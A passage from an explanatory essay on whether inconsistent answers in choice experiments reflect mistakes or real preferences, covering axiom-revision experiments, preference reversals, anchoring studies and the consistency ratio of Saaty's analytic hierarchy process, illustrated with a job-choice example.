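| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If A is your choice from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Stochastic dominance | Choose the gamble with the better chance of a large prize, however one defines "large" | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
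| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse your choice | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two gambles share with another shared part must not reverse your choice | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | Give the same answer when the same question returns | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

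The last three columns give percentages of violations, and the columns before them give percentages of people. The violation rates do not show which axiom is hardest to follow, because people had four chances to violate stochastic dominance and only one to violate branch independence.

Nielsen and Rehbeck call an axiom violation a mistake if the person would not keep it after understanding what the axiom and her choices imply. By this definition, they conclude that about half of the violations by people who wanted to follow an axiom were mistakes in choosing gambles. They do not claim that violations of these axioms are always mistakes.

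The unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret. Some people probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts as they were the first time they could revise a violation of a given axiom and 40% the last time, though chance could explain this increase. In a version that charged people $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to the rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. But a person can also leave a conflict unresolved because they value the rule in general and want an exception to it.

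### Which axioms do people return to?

The overall figure of 47% averages over large differences between the axioms. Stochastic dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts, and people changed their gambles to fit it in only 29% of those 194. For independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different axiom from independence, they did so in 78% of conflicts.

Bayle and colleagues re-analysed the same data one axiom at a time. They confirmed that people preferred each axiom to its reversed version, and that selecting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. But they objected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's analysis of the revisions treated several violations by one person as if they came from different people, and gave more weight to axioms with more questions. They instead calculated what share of their violations each person corrected by changing their gambles, and compared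 this share for each axiom with the share for its control. Only transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives showed a clear difference.

This demanding comparison tests whether people correct violations of an axiom more often than violations of an absurd rule they also selected. For consistency, people changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 79% of conflicts, but there were only seven conflicts with its control rule to compare them with. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that so few cases make a difference hard to detect. An interviewer therefore can't conclude from the lack of a detected difference that people don't mind giving different answers to the same question.

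The result for independence is more convincing because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that axiom online with 500 people. Those who had selected independence and then violated it changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 31% of conflicts. The rate was also 31% for the reversed version of independence, so these people were not revising because of anything special about the real axiom.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people in the United States, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had selected and violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its control axiom. They left most of them uncorrected even though they seemed to accept the axiom. Both figures are far below the 71% and 17% that the same measure gives for the original laboratory data. People online may have paid less attention,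 since 51% of them selected the control axiom, compared with 12% in the laboratory.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that complexity may partly explain why people return to some axioms and not others. In the original experiment, stochastic dominance, independence and branch independence involved mixtures of gambles, and people may not have recognised their choices as violations even after an explanation. Transitivity requires only three comparisons between whole gambles. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people who violate independence may simply reject it. An interviewer should explain again with an easier example if a patient hasn't followed the explanation, but leave her answer alone if she has followed it and disagrees. The revision rates don't distinguish between these patients.

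### Arguments for both sides

A person shown only the rule she broke sees the argument against her choices but not the argument for them. In 2024, Steven Humphrey and Nina-Yasmin Kruse published a larger version of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, with 147 participants and real payments, in which they presented an argument for each side. Herweg and colleagues and Bayle and colleagues both discuss Humphrey and Kruse's work.

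People first faced two problems, each a choice between two gambles that shared the same outcome on 75 of 100 lottery tickets. Those who violated independence then read an argument for obeying it, while those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's pattern, which is to take the safer gamble in one problem and the riskier one in the other. Everyone then chose again.

| | Obeyed independence afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
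|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it at first (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Violated it at first (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people violating independence went from 60 to 61. If Humphrey and Kruse had presented only the argument for independence to those who violated it, they would have seen 32 of 60 people switch to complying, and could easily have concluded that most violations were mistakes. With only the argument for Allais's pattern, they would have seen 33 of 87 people abandon independence, and might have concluded that obeying it was often a mistake.

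The arguments had an effect that doesn't show in the totals. At first, people violated independence about equally often in each direction. After reading the arguments, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 violated independence in the opposite way, taking the riskier gamble where he would take the safer one and vice versa. Nobody had given them a reason for the opposite pattern, and 16 people switched from it to choices that obeyed independence, while only two did the reverse. This suggests that people correct a violation more readily when they see no good reason for it.

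Humphrey and Kruse reached a similar conclusion in another study in 2025. Their results also suggest why Nielsen and Rehbeck found more correction. Nielsen and Rehbeck presented an abstract rule before people had seen any gamble that might give them a reason to break it, so people later judged their choices against a rule they had already accepted. Humphrey and Kruse let people choose first and then gave them an argument about those particular choices.

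Each order has a drawback. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people in their experiment in effect advise themselves, whereas an argument from an experimenter comes from an authority. But someone who has just approved a rule may also feel that she ought to stick to it. And if an argument about one pair of gambles persuades her, the interviewer may still not learn whether she accepts the axiom elsewhere.

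### Who gets a chance to revise?

Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected a rule and then broken it. Someone who rejected independence at the start, violated it and would have defended her choices never reached the final stage for that axiom. Herweg and colleagues instead let everyone revise all the relevant choices, including those that already fitted the axioms.

Herweg and colleagues recruited 349 people at the University of Bonn and tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and their own version of consistency, which required people to treat two gambles alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes. They left out the absurd rules used as control axioms, because these can make ordinary rules look more attractive. They also called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". People selected them 61% of the time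 on average, ranging from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence.

The gambles were designed so that someone might have a reason to violate an axiom. In one problem, a random number determined which column paid, and people could see what each gamble would pay in each column.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

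Both gambles give a 20% chance of €30. Gamble 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and gamble 2 only a 38% chance, so choosing gamble 2 violates stochastic dominance. But someone may still choose it to avoid the regret of the outcome in the last column, where she would get nothing from gamble 1 and know that gamble 2 would have paid €30.

Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up selecting the axiom and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up not selecting it and still violating it. In the two main versions of the experiment, 237 people each faced four axioms, which gave 948 cases. In 59% of them the person never violated the axiom, and in another 16% the behaviour fitted neither definition. About 70% of the remaining cases were intentional violations and about 30% mistakes.

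The 70% figure therefore describes the clear violations, which make up a quarter of all cases. Counting people instead of cases gives a similar ratio. About a third of participants made only one clear kind of violation, and roughly two-thirds of them did so intentionally. More than half of participants did not fit any of the clear categories.

The definition of "intentional" is also broad. It covers any violation by a participant who prefers to choose her own gambles and then changes nothing, whether she thought hard about the conflict or just wanted to finish. A violation counts as a mistake only if she changes at least one choice. In most of the intentional cases, the participant had not selected the axiom at the start. She had selected it and then changed her mind in only 29%. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone may decline to select an axiom because she expects to follow it anyway.

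Herweg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the people who had selected the axiom in the first stage, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, to check how much the result depends on including the others.

| Axiom | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only those who first selected the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
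| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Including only people who said they wanted to follow an axiom lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. This makes the axioms look more widely accepted than they are, because it leaves out people who reject them from the start. An interviewer who wants to know whether people accept an axiom needs to include everyone. If he already knows that a client wants to follow it, the narrower group is a better guide to what she might do when she sees that she has violated it.

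The layout of the gambles affected the violations themselves. In the two main versions, which showed what both gambles would pay for the same random number, 52% of people violated stochastic dominance at least once. Another 112 people saw the same problems with only the prizes and their probabilities, listed in order of size, and none of them violated it. This layout made the better gamble easy to recognise but also hid the comparison that might cause regret, so the experiment doesn't show which effect mattered more. For the other three axioms, the simpler layout did not make the violations look more like mistakes, and between 71% and 87% of the clear cases were still intentional.

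The two experiments appear to have produced opposite results on transitivity, but they used different kinds of gambles. According to Bayle and colleagues, two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three transitivity tests contained an option that was clearly better on average and carried less risk of a bad result. A cycle in those tests is probably a slip that people can see once someone points it out. Herweg and colleagues used gambles in which each choice in a cycle could avoid a different regret. Nadia's cycle is more like the cycles in that experiment, because she has a reason for each of her three choices. An interviewer therefore can't expect her to correct it just because students corrected careless cycles in a laboratory.

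### Retirement savings

Many people have to decide how much risk to take with a pension. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball surveyed 596 students about hypothetical retirement investments. The students first answered questions that presented related investment choices in different ways. The researchers then showed them answers that conflicted under the axioms of expected utility theory and let them reconsider.

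Nielsen and Rehbeck write that, unlike in their own method, nobody presented the axiom itself to the students as a rule to accept or reject. The students saw the conflict between their answers and could read about it. For example, a student might have chosen differently when an investment plan was shown as a series of steps than when it was shown as one overall gamble. She could then compare the two versions and decide whether she wanted her choices to differ.

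On average, the revised choices fit every axiom better except the one concerning regret. This agrees with the other evidence that people are less willing to give up a violation when they have a reason for it. But the prizes were hypothetical, and a twenty-year-old student may find it hard to imagine what she will want at seventy. The revisions show how students responded to a conflict in their answers, but not whether the new choices would give them a better pension.

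### A better answer or an obedient one?

Someone who changes an answer after seeing a conflict has more information than before. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore treat her revised choices as closer to what she wants. But she also knows that an experimenter has singled out her answers for a second look, and she may guess that he wants them to be consistent.

The control axioms give a rough idea of how often people revise out of obedience. People who had selected an absurd rule and then broken it changed their gambles to fit the rule in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the real axioms. People who select absurd rules may be unusually obedient or confused, so a fairer comparison uses only those who had selected both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their gambles to fit in 40% of conflicts with the real axiom and 19% of conflicts with the opposite. Obedience could explain part of the revision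 in the laboratory, but probably not all of it.

Benjamin and colleagues raise a different objection, which Herweg and colleagues quote. If an experimenter presents a simple rule and mentions no reason to break it, any pressure on participants favours the axiom. Control axioms can't rule this out, because a person who would never obey an absurd rule may still accept a sensible-looking one if nobody has told her what could be wrong with it.

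Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment also gives reason to doubt that careful thought leads people towards independence. They gave people a test with questions whose first, intuitive answer is wrong, so a high score suggests a habit of checking. When people had violated independence, those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit the axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores changed their gambles 27% of the time and dropped the axiom 30% of the time. If careful thought favoured independence, one would expect the high scorers to favour it more strongly.

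People who changed their gambles also acted sooner, first clicking after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick decision may reflect a strong preference for the axiom, but it could also mean that someone accepted it without much thought. One participant said that the choices that broke the axiom had been the hardest to make, and reported switching them all to match it. This person seems to have used the axiom to form a preference where they had little of one before, as the constructive view would predict.

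Experiments that never mention an axiom put less pressure on people to obey one. Herweg and colleagues review several in which people faced the same problems again or had a chance to revise their choices. Overall, the choices became more consistent with expected utility theory, so some inconsistency seems to disappear when people choose again. Nielsen and Rehbeck object that people in such experiments may not know what their choices imply, so it is unclear whether the later answer is better or just different.

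An interviewer can reduce the pressure by giving the best argument for each answer before asking which one the person wants to keep. Kruse tested a version of this by having some people read arguments for and against independence, while others read only the argument against their own choices. Reading both did not change how likely people were to switch, so they were probably not just following the last advice they read. But they chose again in the same session, with the arguments still fresh. If a patient changes her answer about two treatments during an interview, asking her again a week later, without the argument in front of her, would show whether the new answer lasts.

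## Is there a settled preference behind the answers?

A patient who repeats her answer a week later may have known what she wanted all along, or she may just remember what she said. The difference matters if an interviewer wants to change an inconsistent answer, because he needs something to change it towards. The obvious candidate is a preference that the patient already had but reported badly. If she had no such preference, he can make her answers consistent, but he can't claim to have made them more accurate.

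### A likely small prize and an unlikely large one

Much of the doubt about prior preferences began with preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets such as these:

- the safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

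The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. About an hour after choosing, people imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Their prices were typically 7 cents below the average payout for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. For this pair, that would mean asking $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot. Many people who priced the long shot higher had chosen the safe bet.

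Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They weren't indifferent, because they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later agreed with their choices. Random slips in choosing or pricing don't explain the results either. If people had one true preference and sometimes slipped, more of the slips should have gone the other way, but 42.5% of the answers combined choosing the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, and only 3.1% showed the opposite reversal. When Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model based on that explanation, the equations had no real solution.

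They then tried to rule out carelessness. Fourteen students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and practice. They made every choice and set every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Eleven of the fourteen still produced reversals. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino also produced reversals. For one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

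In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear, with experiments they said were designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they worked from a list of thirteen possible flaws, including that people may behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They strengthened the incentives, let people say they were indifferent and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals remained. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participants, and many people still reversed their preferences.

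### Which answer is the mistake?

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.88 and the long shot at $7.50. If she values each bet at exactly the price she gave, her preferences form a cycle. Otherwise, at least one price doesn't match what she would choose. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished these possibilities by also offering people a sum of money between their two prices, such as $5 for this woman.

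| Long shot or $5? | Safe bet or $5? | What her answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $5 | Her choices form a cycle |
| $5 | $5 | Her price for the long shot is too high |
| Long shot | Safe bet | Her price for the safe bet is too low |
| $5 | Safe bet | Both prices are off |

Only 10% of the reversals involved a cycle. High prices for the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds.

Choices are biased too, so an interviewer can't assume that they reveal what people want and correct only the prices. A price is "too high" here only in the sense that it is higher than her choices imply. In an earlier study by Slovic, people adjusted pairs of options until they were equally good. When they later had to choose, they tended to take the option that was better on the more important feature, such as the baseball player with the better batting average. If the options really were equally good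 to them, that feature should not have decided the choice so often.

People also seem to think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. When they price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. In a second experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, the size of the possible losses affected people's choices but not their prices, and the size of the possible winnings affected their prices but not their choices. A single stored value for each bet would not produce this pattern. One student explained that a bet's worth to him had changed because he was no longer comparing it with another.

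Slovic concludes that when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people construct a preference on the spot rather than reading it from a master list. They might, for example, look for the most important difference between the options or ignore what the options have in common, and the question format influences which method they use. On this account, neither the woman's choice nor her price is the true answer, and an interviewer who "corrects" one of them is favouring the format that produced the other.

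### Consistent answers from an arbitrary number

An interviewer who sees a reversal at least knows that something is wrong. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), found a case where the answers look orderly, so the interviewer has no such sign.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then stated the most she would pay. The answers counted because each student could end up buying one of the products. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. The digits shifted the prices students offered, but more than 95% still ranked related products sensibly, valuing the keyboard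 above a cordless trackball and the better of two wines above the ordinary one.

The students may not have known what the products were worth and taken the number as a hint. Ariely and colleagues therefore turned to an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which people could fully experience before pricing it. In one experiment, 90 students heard a sample and said whether they would listen to it again for a payment based on the first three digits of their social security number. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for 100, 300 and 600 seconds of the noise. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and the others for $3.55.

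The order of the questions mattered too. Some students priced the shortest noise first and others the longest.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups asked for more money to hear more noise, but their prices for the same noise differed by nearly $2. In Ariely and colleagues' explanation, a person begins with a range of prices she could accept, and almost anything can influence where in that range her first answer falls. She then treats that answer as a precedent and adjusts later answers to fit it.

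In another experiment, the suggested payment changed from one sound to the next. Some students considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and others considered the same amounts in reverse. By the third sound everyone had seen all three amounts, but those who started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who started with 90 cents asked for 63. The first amount affected their answers more than the latest one, even though the first had come with a different sound.

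The answers could therefore pass a consistency test without expressing a preference that existed before the interview. Ariely and colleagues point out that someone who remembers all her past choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it, whatever produced her first choice. One of their experiments included a consistency check. After a person named each price, the computer asked whether she would accept 5 cents less and whether she would accept 5 cents more. If her replies didn't fit her price, it told her so and asked her to reconsider. People who had first considered a payment of 50 cents still asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for people who had first considered 10. Because such a check only looks for conflicts between answers, it can't detect an influence that moves all of them together.

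That does not make every preference arbitrary. The students knew which wine they preferred, even if they didn't know what it was worth to them. When they ranked the noise among other nuisances, such as missing a bus or finding the milk had gone off, the social security number had no detectable effect on where they placed it. So an interviewer may have good reason to trust how someone ranks things while doubting the amounts they give.

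Rates of exchange between two experiences are less settled, even when no money is involved. In a last experiment, people said how long they would listen to the noise to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. They would tolerate 82 seconds on average if their first question had mentioned one minute of noise, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three minutes. People name the same kind of rate when they say how much extra pay would make up for an hour of travel.

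### Can practice reveal a preference?

Charles Plott, who had failed with Grether to make reversals disappear, later offered an explanation that allows for both reversals and stable preferences. He had already accepted in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that rational choice theory can fail direct tests, though he thought no alternative accomplished as much. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but don't know them perfectly, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be impulsive or biased. With enough practice and good enough reasons to take care, they make choices that reflect what they wanted all along.

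This would give the corrective view the settled preference it needs to correct answers toward. The interviewer wouldn't have to guess which answer was wrong, because practice would reveal it. It also fits a common picture in economics, in which mistakes hide the preferences of a rational agent inside the person.

Several experiments seem to support Plott. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reports that reversals nearly vanished after the experimenters had traded against people a few times. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people bid for bets in an auction where the second-best bid set the price. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer favoured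 one direction. When people priced bets individually instead, the results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth.

However, people could have stopped reversing for other reasons. Someone who loses money to a trader whenever her price conflicts with her choice can learn to match the two without learning what either bet is worth to her. In an auction, she can also copy other people. Ariely and colleagues note that the bidders in Cox and Grether's experiment adjusted their bids in response to the market price.

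A better test is to start people from different arbitrary numbers and see whether practice brings them to the same price. Ariely and colleagues did this with 53 students, who bid in groups of six to eight to be paid for listening to the noise. In each of nine rounds, the three lowest bidders heard it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Groups that had first considered 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per sound, while those that had first considered a dollar earned 59 cents. Bids grew more alike within each group over the nine rounds, but the gap between the two sets of groups did not narrow. Someone who watched only one group might have mistaken its stable price for the students' true valuation.

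This is strong evidence against the idea that a little practice in a market is enough. Plott could still reply that nine rounds in 25 minutes aren't much experience. But unless he says in advance how much experience is enough, he can explain any failure to converge this way. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for Plott's hypothesis mixed.

Even people who have true preferences may not find them through practice. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which people learn what they like by trying things, and each trial means giving up something else. Someone who overrates a dish will order it and find out, but someone who underrates it may never order it again. Her choices eventually become stable, but they may not match her true preferences. Learning is also less likely for things that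 are rare or expensive. A patient can't try two cancer treatments several times each, and a town can't drain its wetland for a year to see how much people miss it.

Preferences can also become stable without having existed beforehand. *Constructing Stable Preferences* describes how a preference may settle as someone gains experience. A parent buying a first pushchair has to work out how much its weight matters compared with its other features. An experienced buyer has largely worked this out, and her choices vary less. Plott would say that she discovered her preference, and Slovic that she constructed it. Her steady choices fit both accounts, so asking her the same question twice can show how settled her preference is but not how it came about.

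### Building a preference in an interview

When people can't practice, an interviewer can try to help them form a preference carefully. This idea came partly from dissatisfaction with contingent valuation surveys. In one such survey, the amount people offered to pay to clean up a single polluted lake in Ontario did not differ significantly from the amount they offered for all the polluted lakes there. Slovic describes another study in which 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

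In 1993 Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that if such surveys construct values anyway, their designers should do it deliberately. They compared the designer's job to an architect's rather than an archaeologist's. Instead of asking for one sum of money, the interviewer uses *multi-attribute utility theory* to break the problem into parts. He asks the person what matters to her, how well each option does on each count, and how much each count matters relative to the others. He then combines the answers into an overall score.

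Nadia, the accountant with three job offers, cares about pay, interesting work and a short commute. Suppose that on each of these the best job gets 100 points, the worst gets 0, and she places the other halfway. With equal weights all three jobs score 50, so the scores don't help her choose. To set the weights, the interviewer asks whether she would rather go from the worst pay to the best or from the dullest work to the most interesting, and how much more that improvement would be worth to her than the other.

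| Job | Pay | Interest | Journey | Score if weights are 50%, 30%, 20% | Score if weights are 40%, 40%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Hospital | 50 | 100 | 0 | 55 | 60 |
| University | 0 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 40 |

The weights replace the circle in her original answers with a ranking, and give her a reason for it that she can check.

### Is this just steering?

Moving ten percentage points of weight from pay to interest changes the winner from the bank to the hospital. The interviewer could cause that shift without meaning to, perhaps by describing the hospital's work first or by suggesting 40% as a starting point. The experiments with the noise give good reason to think this could happen. The constructive view then faces a difficult objection. If Nadia had no preference beforehand, there is nothing to compare the result with, and so no way to tell whether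 the interviewer helped her or led her.

One reply is to judge the process instead of the result. Slovic cites the decision analyst Philippe Delquié, who asks for a process that is transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. The philosopher Douglas MacLean applies a similar idea to medicine. If the way a doctor presents two treatments helps form the patient's preference, the doctor can't avoid influencing her just by giving her the facts and letting her decide. MacLean thinks the doctor should influence her preference consciously and without dominating her, through a longer conversation than is usual. But he offers no simple guidelines, and a doctor who is dominating a patient may sincerely believe that he isn't.

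Even a well-meaning interviewer may pressure people into changing their answers, as the interviews that Lichtenstein and Slovic held after their roulette experiment illustrate. The experimenter explained the inconsistency to eleven students and urged them to resolve it, becoming more directive if they resisted. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave way only after he showed them how he could use their answers as a money pump. Two refused throughout, insisting that their original answers expressed their true feelings. The experimenter didn't have to favour either bet, because a student could become consistent by changing either a price or a choice. But it is hard to tell whether the three who held out until the money pump were convinced or worn down.

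A stronger reply is that the objection can be tested. An interviewer can vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the topics, the starting numbers and who asks the questions. If people assigned at random to different versions end up with systematically different weights, the procedure is influencing them, even if no one intended it to. The test doesn't require knowing their true preferences. It would also detect the influence that the consistency check missed in the noise experiment, because it compares people who started from different numbers. It can't detect a bias that every version shares. For instance, if no interviewer mentions that the hospital job involves night shifts, all of them may lead Nadia to the same bad choice.

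With a single client, the interviewer can't compare groups, but he can ask about the weights in several ways and see how much her answers change. If they change a lot, he can report the range instead of forcing her to pick a number. Suppose Nadia is sure that the journey should get 20% of the weight, but her weight for pay varies between 40% and 50%, with the rest going to interest. The bank wins if pay gets more than about 47%, and the hospital wins if it gets less. The university always scores 20 points below the hospital, so she can turn it down now and take more time to choose between the other two.

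## How are inconsistent answers repaired, and does repair improve decisions?

Nadia's interviewer needs only two comparisons to set her three weights, one of pay against interest and one of interest against the journey. A third, of pay against the journey, would let him check the first two, but her answer might conflict with them. The *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, makes such checks part of the interview. It includes a test for whether a person's answers conflict too much and a method for reducing the conflict.

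*The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Saaty, 1999) describes a procedure in which people compare criteria two at a time. For each pair, they say how many times more important one criterion is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. They compare the options under each criterion in the same way, and the analyst turns the answers into weights and adds up a score for each option. Eight criteria make 28 pairs, although seven well-chosen comparisons would be enough to determine the weights. Saaty wants the extra answers because conflicts among them can lead people to better judgements.

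### From ratios to weights

Suppose Nadia says that pay is twice as important as interest, that interest is three times as important as the journey, and that pay and the journey are equally important. Her first two answers imply that pay is six times as important as the journey, so the third conflicts with them.

| | Pay | Interest | Journey | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
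| Interest | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.37 |
| Journey | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.22 |

In a consistent table, each entry is the row's weight divided by the column's weight. Multiplying each entry in a row by its column's weight and adding the results therefore gives the row's weight times the number of items, which is 3 here. No set of weights gives 3 times the row's weight in every row of Nadia's table. But one set gives the same multiple in every row, and Saaty uses that set. For pay, the sum is 1 × 0.407 + 2 × 0.370 + 1 × 0.224 = 1.371, which is about 3.37 times pay's weight of 0.407.

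This multiple is the table's largest eigenvalue, λmax. It equals the number of items, n, if the table is perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. Saaty's *consistency index* is

CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1) = (3.367 − 3) / 2 = 0.184.

To judge whether 0.184 is large, the analyst compares it with the *random index*, the average CI of many tables of the same size with random entries. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) describes generating these tables by drawing each entry above the diagonal independently from Saaty's scale, with every value equally likely, and filling in the reciprocals below. Saaty's random index for three items is 0.58. The *consistency ratio* is the CI divided by the random index, which here is 0.184 / 0.58, or about 0.32. Saaty's rule accepts ratios up to 0.10, so the analyst rejects Nadia's table. If she had said that pay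 was four times as important as the journey, the ratio would have been about 0.02 and the table would have passed.

### Where the 0.10 comes from

Saaty first applied the limit of 0.1 to the consistency index. According to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026), that limit "had no theoretical basis". He later divided the index by its average over random tables and kept 0.1 as the limit for the resulting ratio. A table at this limit is a tenth as inconsistent as the average random table, as *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains. Waldemar Koczkodaj, who proposed a rival index, set its limit at one third.

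Decision Lens, a software company, defends the 0.10 limit with an analogy about orders of magnitude on its help page *What is the impact of inconsistency*. On a scale from 1 to 10, a change of a whole unit alters a judgement, a change of a hundredth is negligible, and a change of a tenth is noticeable but leaves the judgement recognisable. The company concludes that inconsistency should stay at about a tenth, because a much lower limit would leave people no room to change their minds when they learn something. The analogy gives no reason to think that a table with a ratio of 0.09 represents someone well and one with 0.12 represents them badly. Decision Lens also recommends stricter limits for small tables, 0.05 for three items and 0.09 for four.

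The limit also depends on people answering every question. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) points out that if some comparisons are missing and the analyst still uses the random index for complete tables, more tables will pass than Saaty intended. The number of extra passes grows as more comparisons are missing.

### Three repairs of one table

Nadia can make her table perfectly consistent by changing any one of her three answers. The last column below uses the job scores from her earlier interview.

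| Answer she changes | Pay | Interest | Journey | Best job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 | Hospital |
| Pay against journey, from equal to six times as important | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Bank |
| Pay against interest, from twice to one third as important | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Hospital |
| Interest against journey, from three times to half as important | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Bank |

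All three repairs bring the consistency ratio to zero. The most important criterion is pay after the first repair, interest after the second, and pay and the journey together after the third. The analyst can't use the consistency ratio to choose among the repairs, so he has to ask Nadia or use a rule of his own.

### Asking again

Saaty prefers to repair inconsistent answers by asking the respondent about them. *Decision-Making with the AHP* (Saaty, 2001) gives the example of a family comparing eight criteria for buying a house. The family rates the neighbourhood as six times as important as the condition of the house, and their comparisons have a consistency ratio of 0.17.

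The analyst compares each answer with the ratio of the corresponding weights to find the one most worth questioning. The family's weights make the neighbourhood only about 1.1 times as important as the condition, so their answer of 6 is more than five times that ratio, the largest discrepancy in the table. The analyst then calculates the value that the rest of the table implies for this answer, 1/2.2, and invites the family to move as far towards it as they are willing. If they decline, he asks about the next most inconsistent answer. Saaty supposes that they accept 1/2, which lowers the consistency ratio to 0.083, so the table passes.

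Saaty's figures imply that this single revision moves the neighbourhood from second to fourth place among the criteria and cuts its weight from about 0.19 to 0.10. If someone in the family had misread the question, the analyst has prevented a real mistake, but if they meant their original answer, he has persuaded them to give the neighbourhood less weight than they wanted.

Saaty insists that revisions should be voluntary. He thinks human judgement is bound to be somewhat inconsistent, and that forcing people to remove all inconsistency can distort the weights. If they can't meet the consistency limit with changes they find justified, he advises them to learn more before deciding. He therefore holds a mild version of the corrective view.

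His method for finding the suspect answer doesn't work on Nadia's table. Each of her three answers differs from the ratio of the weights by the same factor, about 1.8, and the factors are always equal when there are only three items. The analyst can show her the conflict but has no reason to start with one answer rather than another.

### Letting a program choose

Some programs repair the answers themselves, usually by looking for the smallest change that is enough. One way to measure the change is to count how many answers are altered. *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold* (2013) presents a method for finding the fewest entries that must change to bring a table within the limit. The method is meant for programs that let the person review her answers, so the result can serve as a list of questions to ask her. Nadia would need to change only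 one answer, but it could be any of the three.

A program could instead look for the smallest change. If it measures size by multiplication, Nadia's three repairs tie again, because each changes one answer by a factor of six. If it measures by subtraction, the smallest repair changes "twice" to "one third", and the hospital wins. But the table could record the same opinions as reciprocals, for example by comparing interest with pay instead of pay with interest. The smallest repair by subtraction would then change the answer about pay and the journey, and the bank would win.

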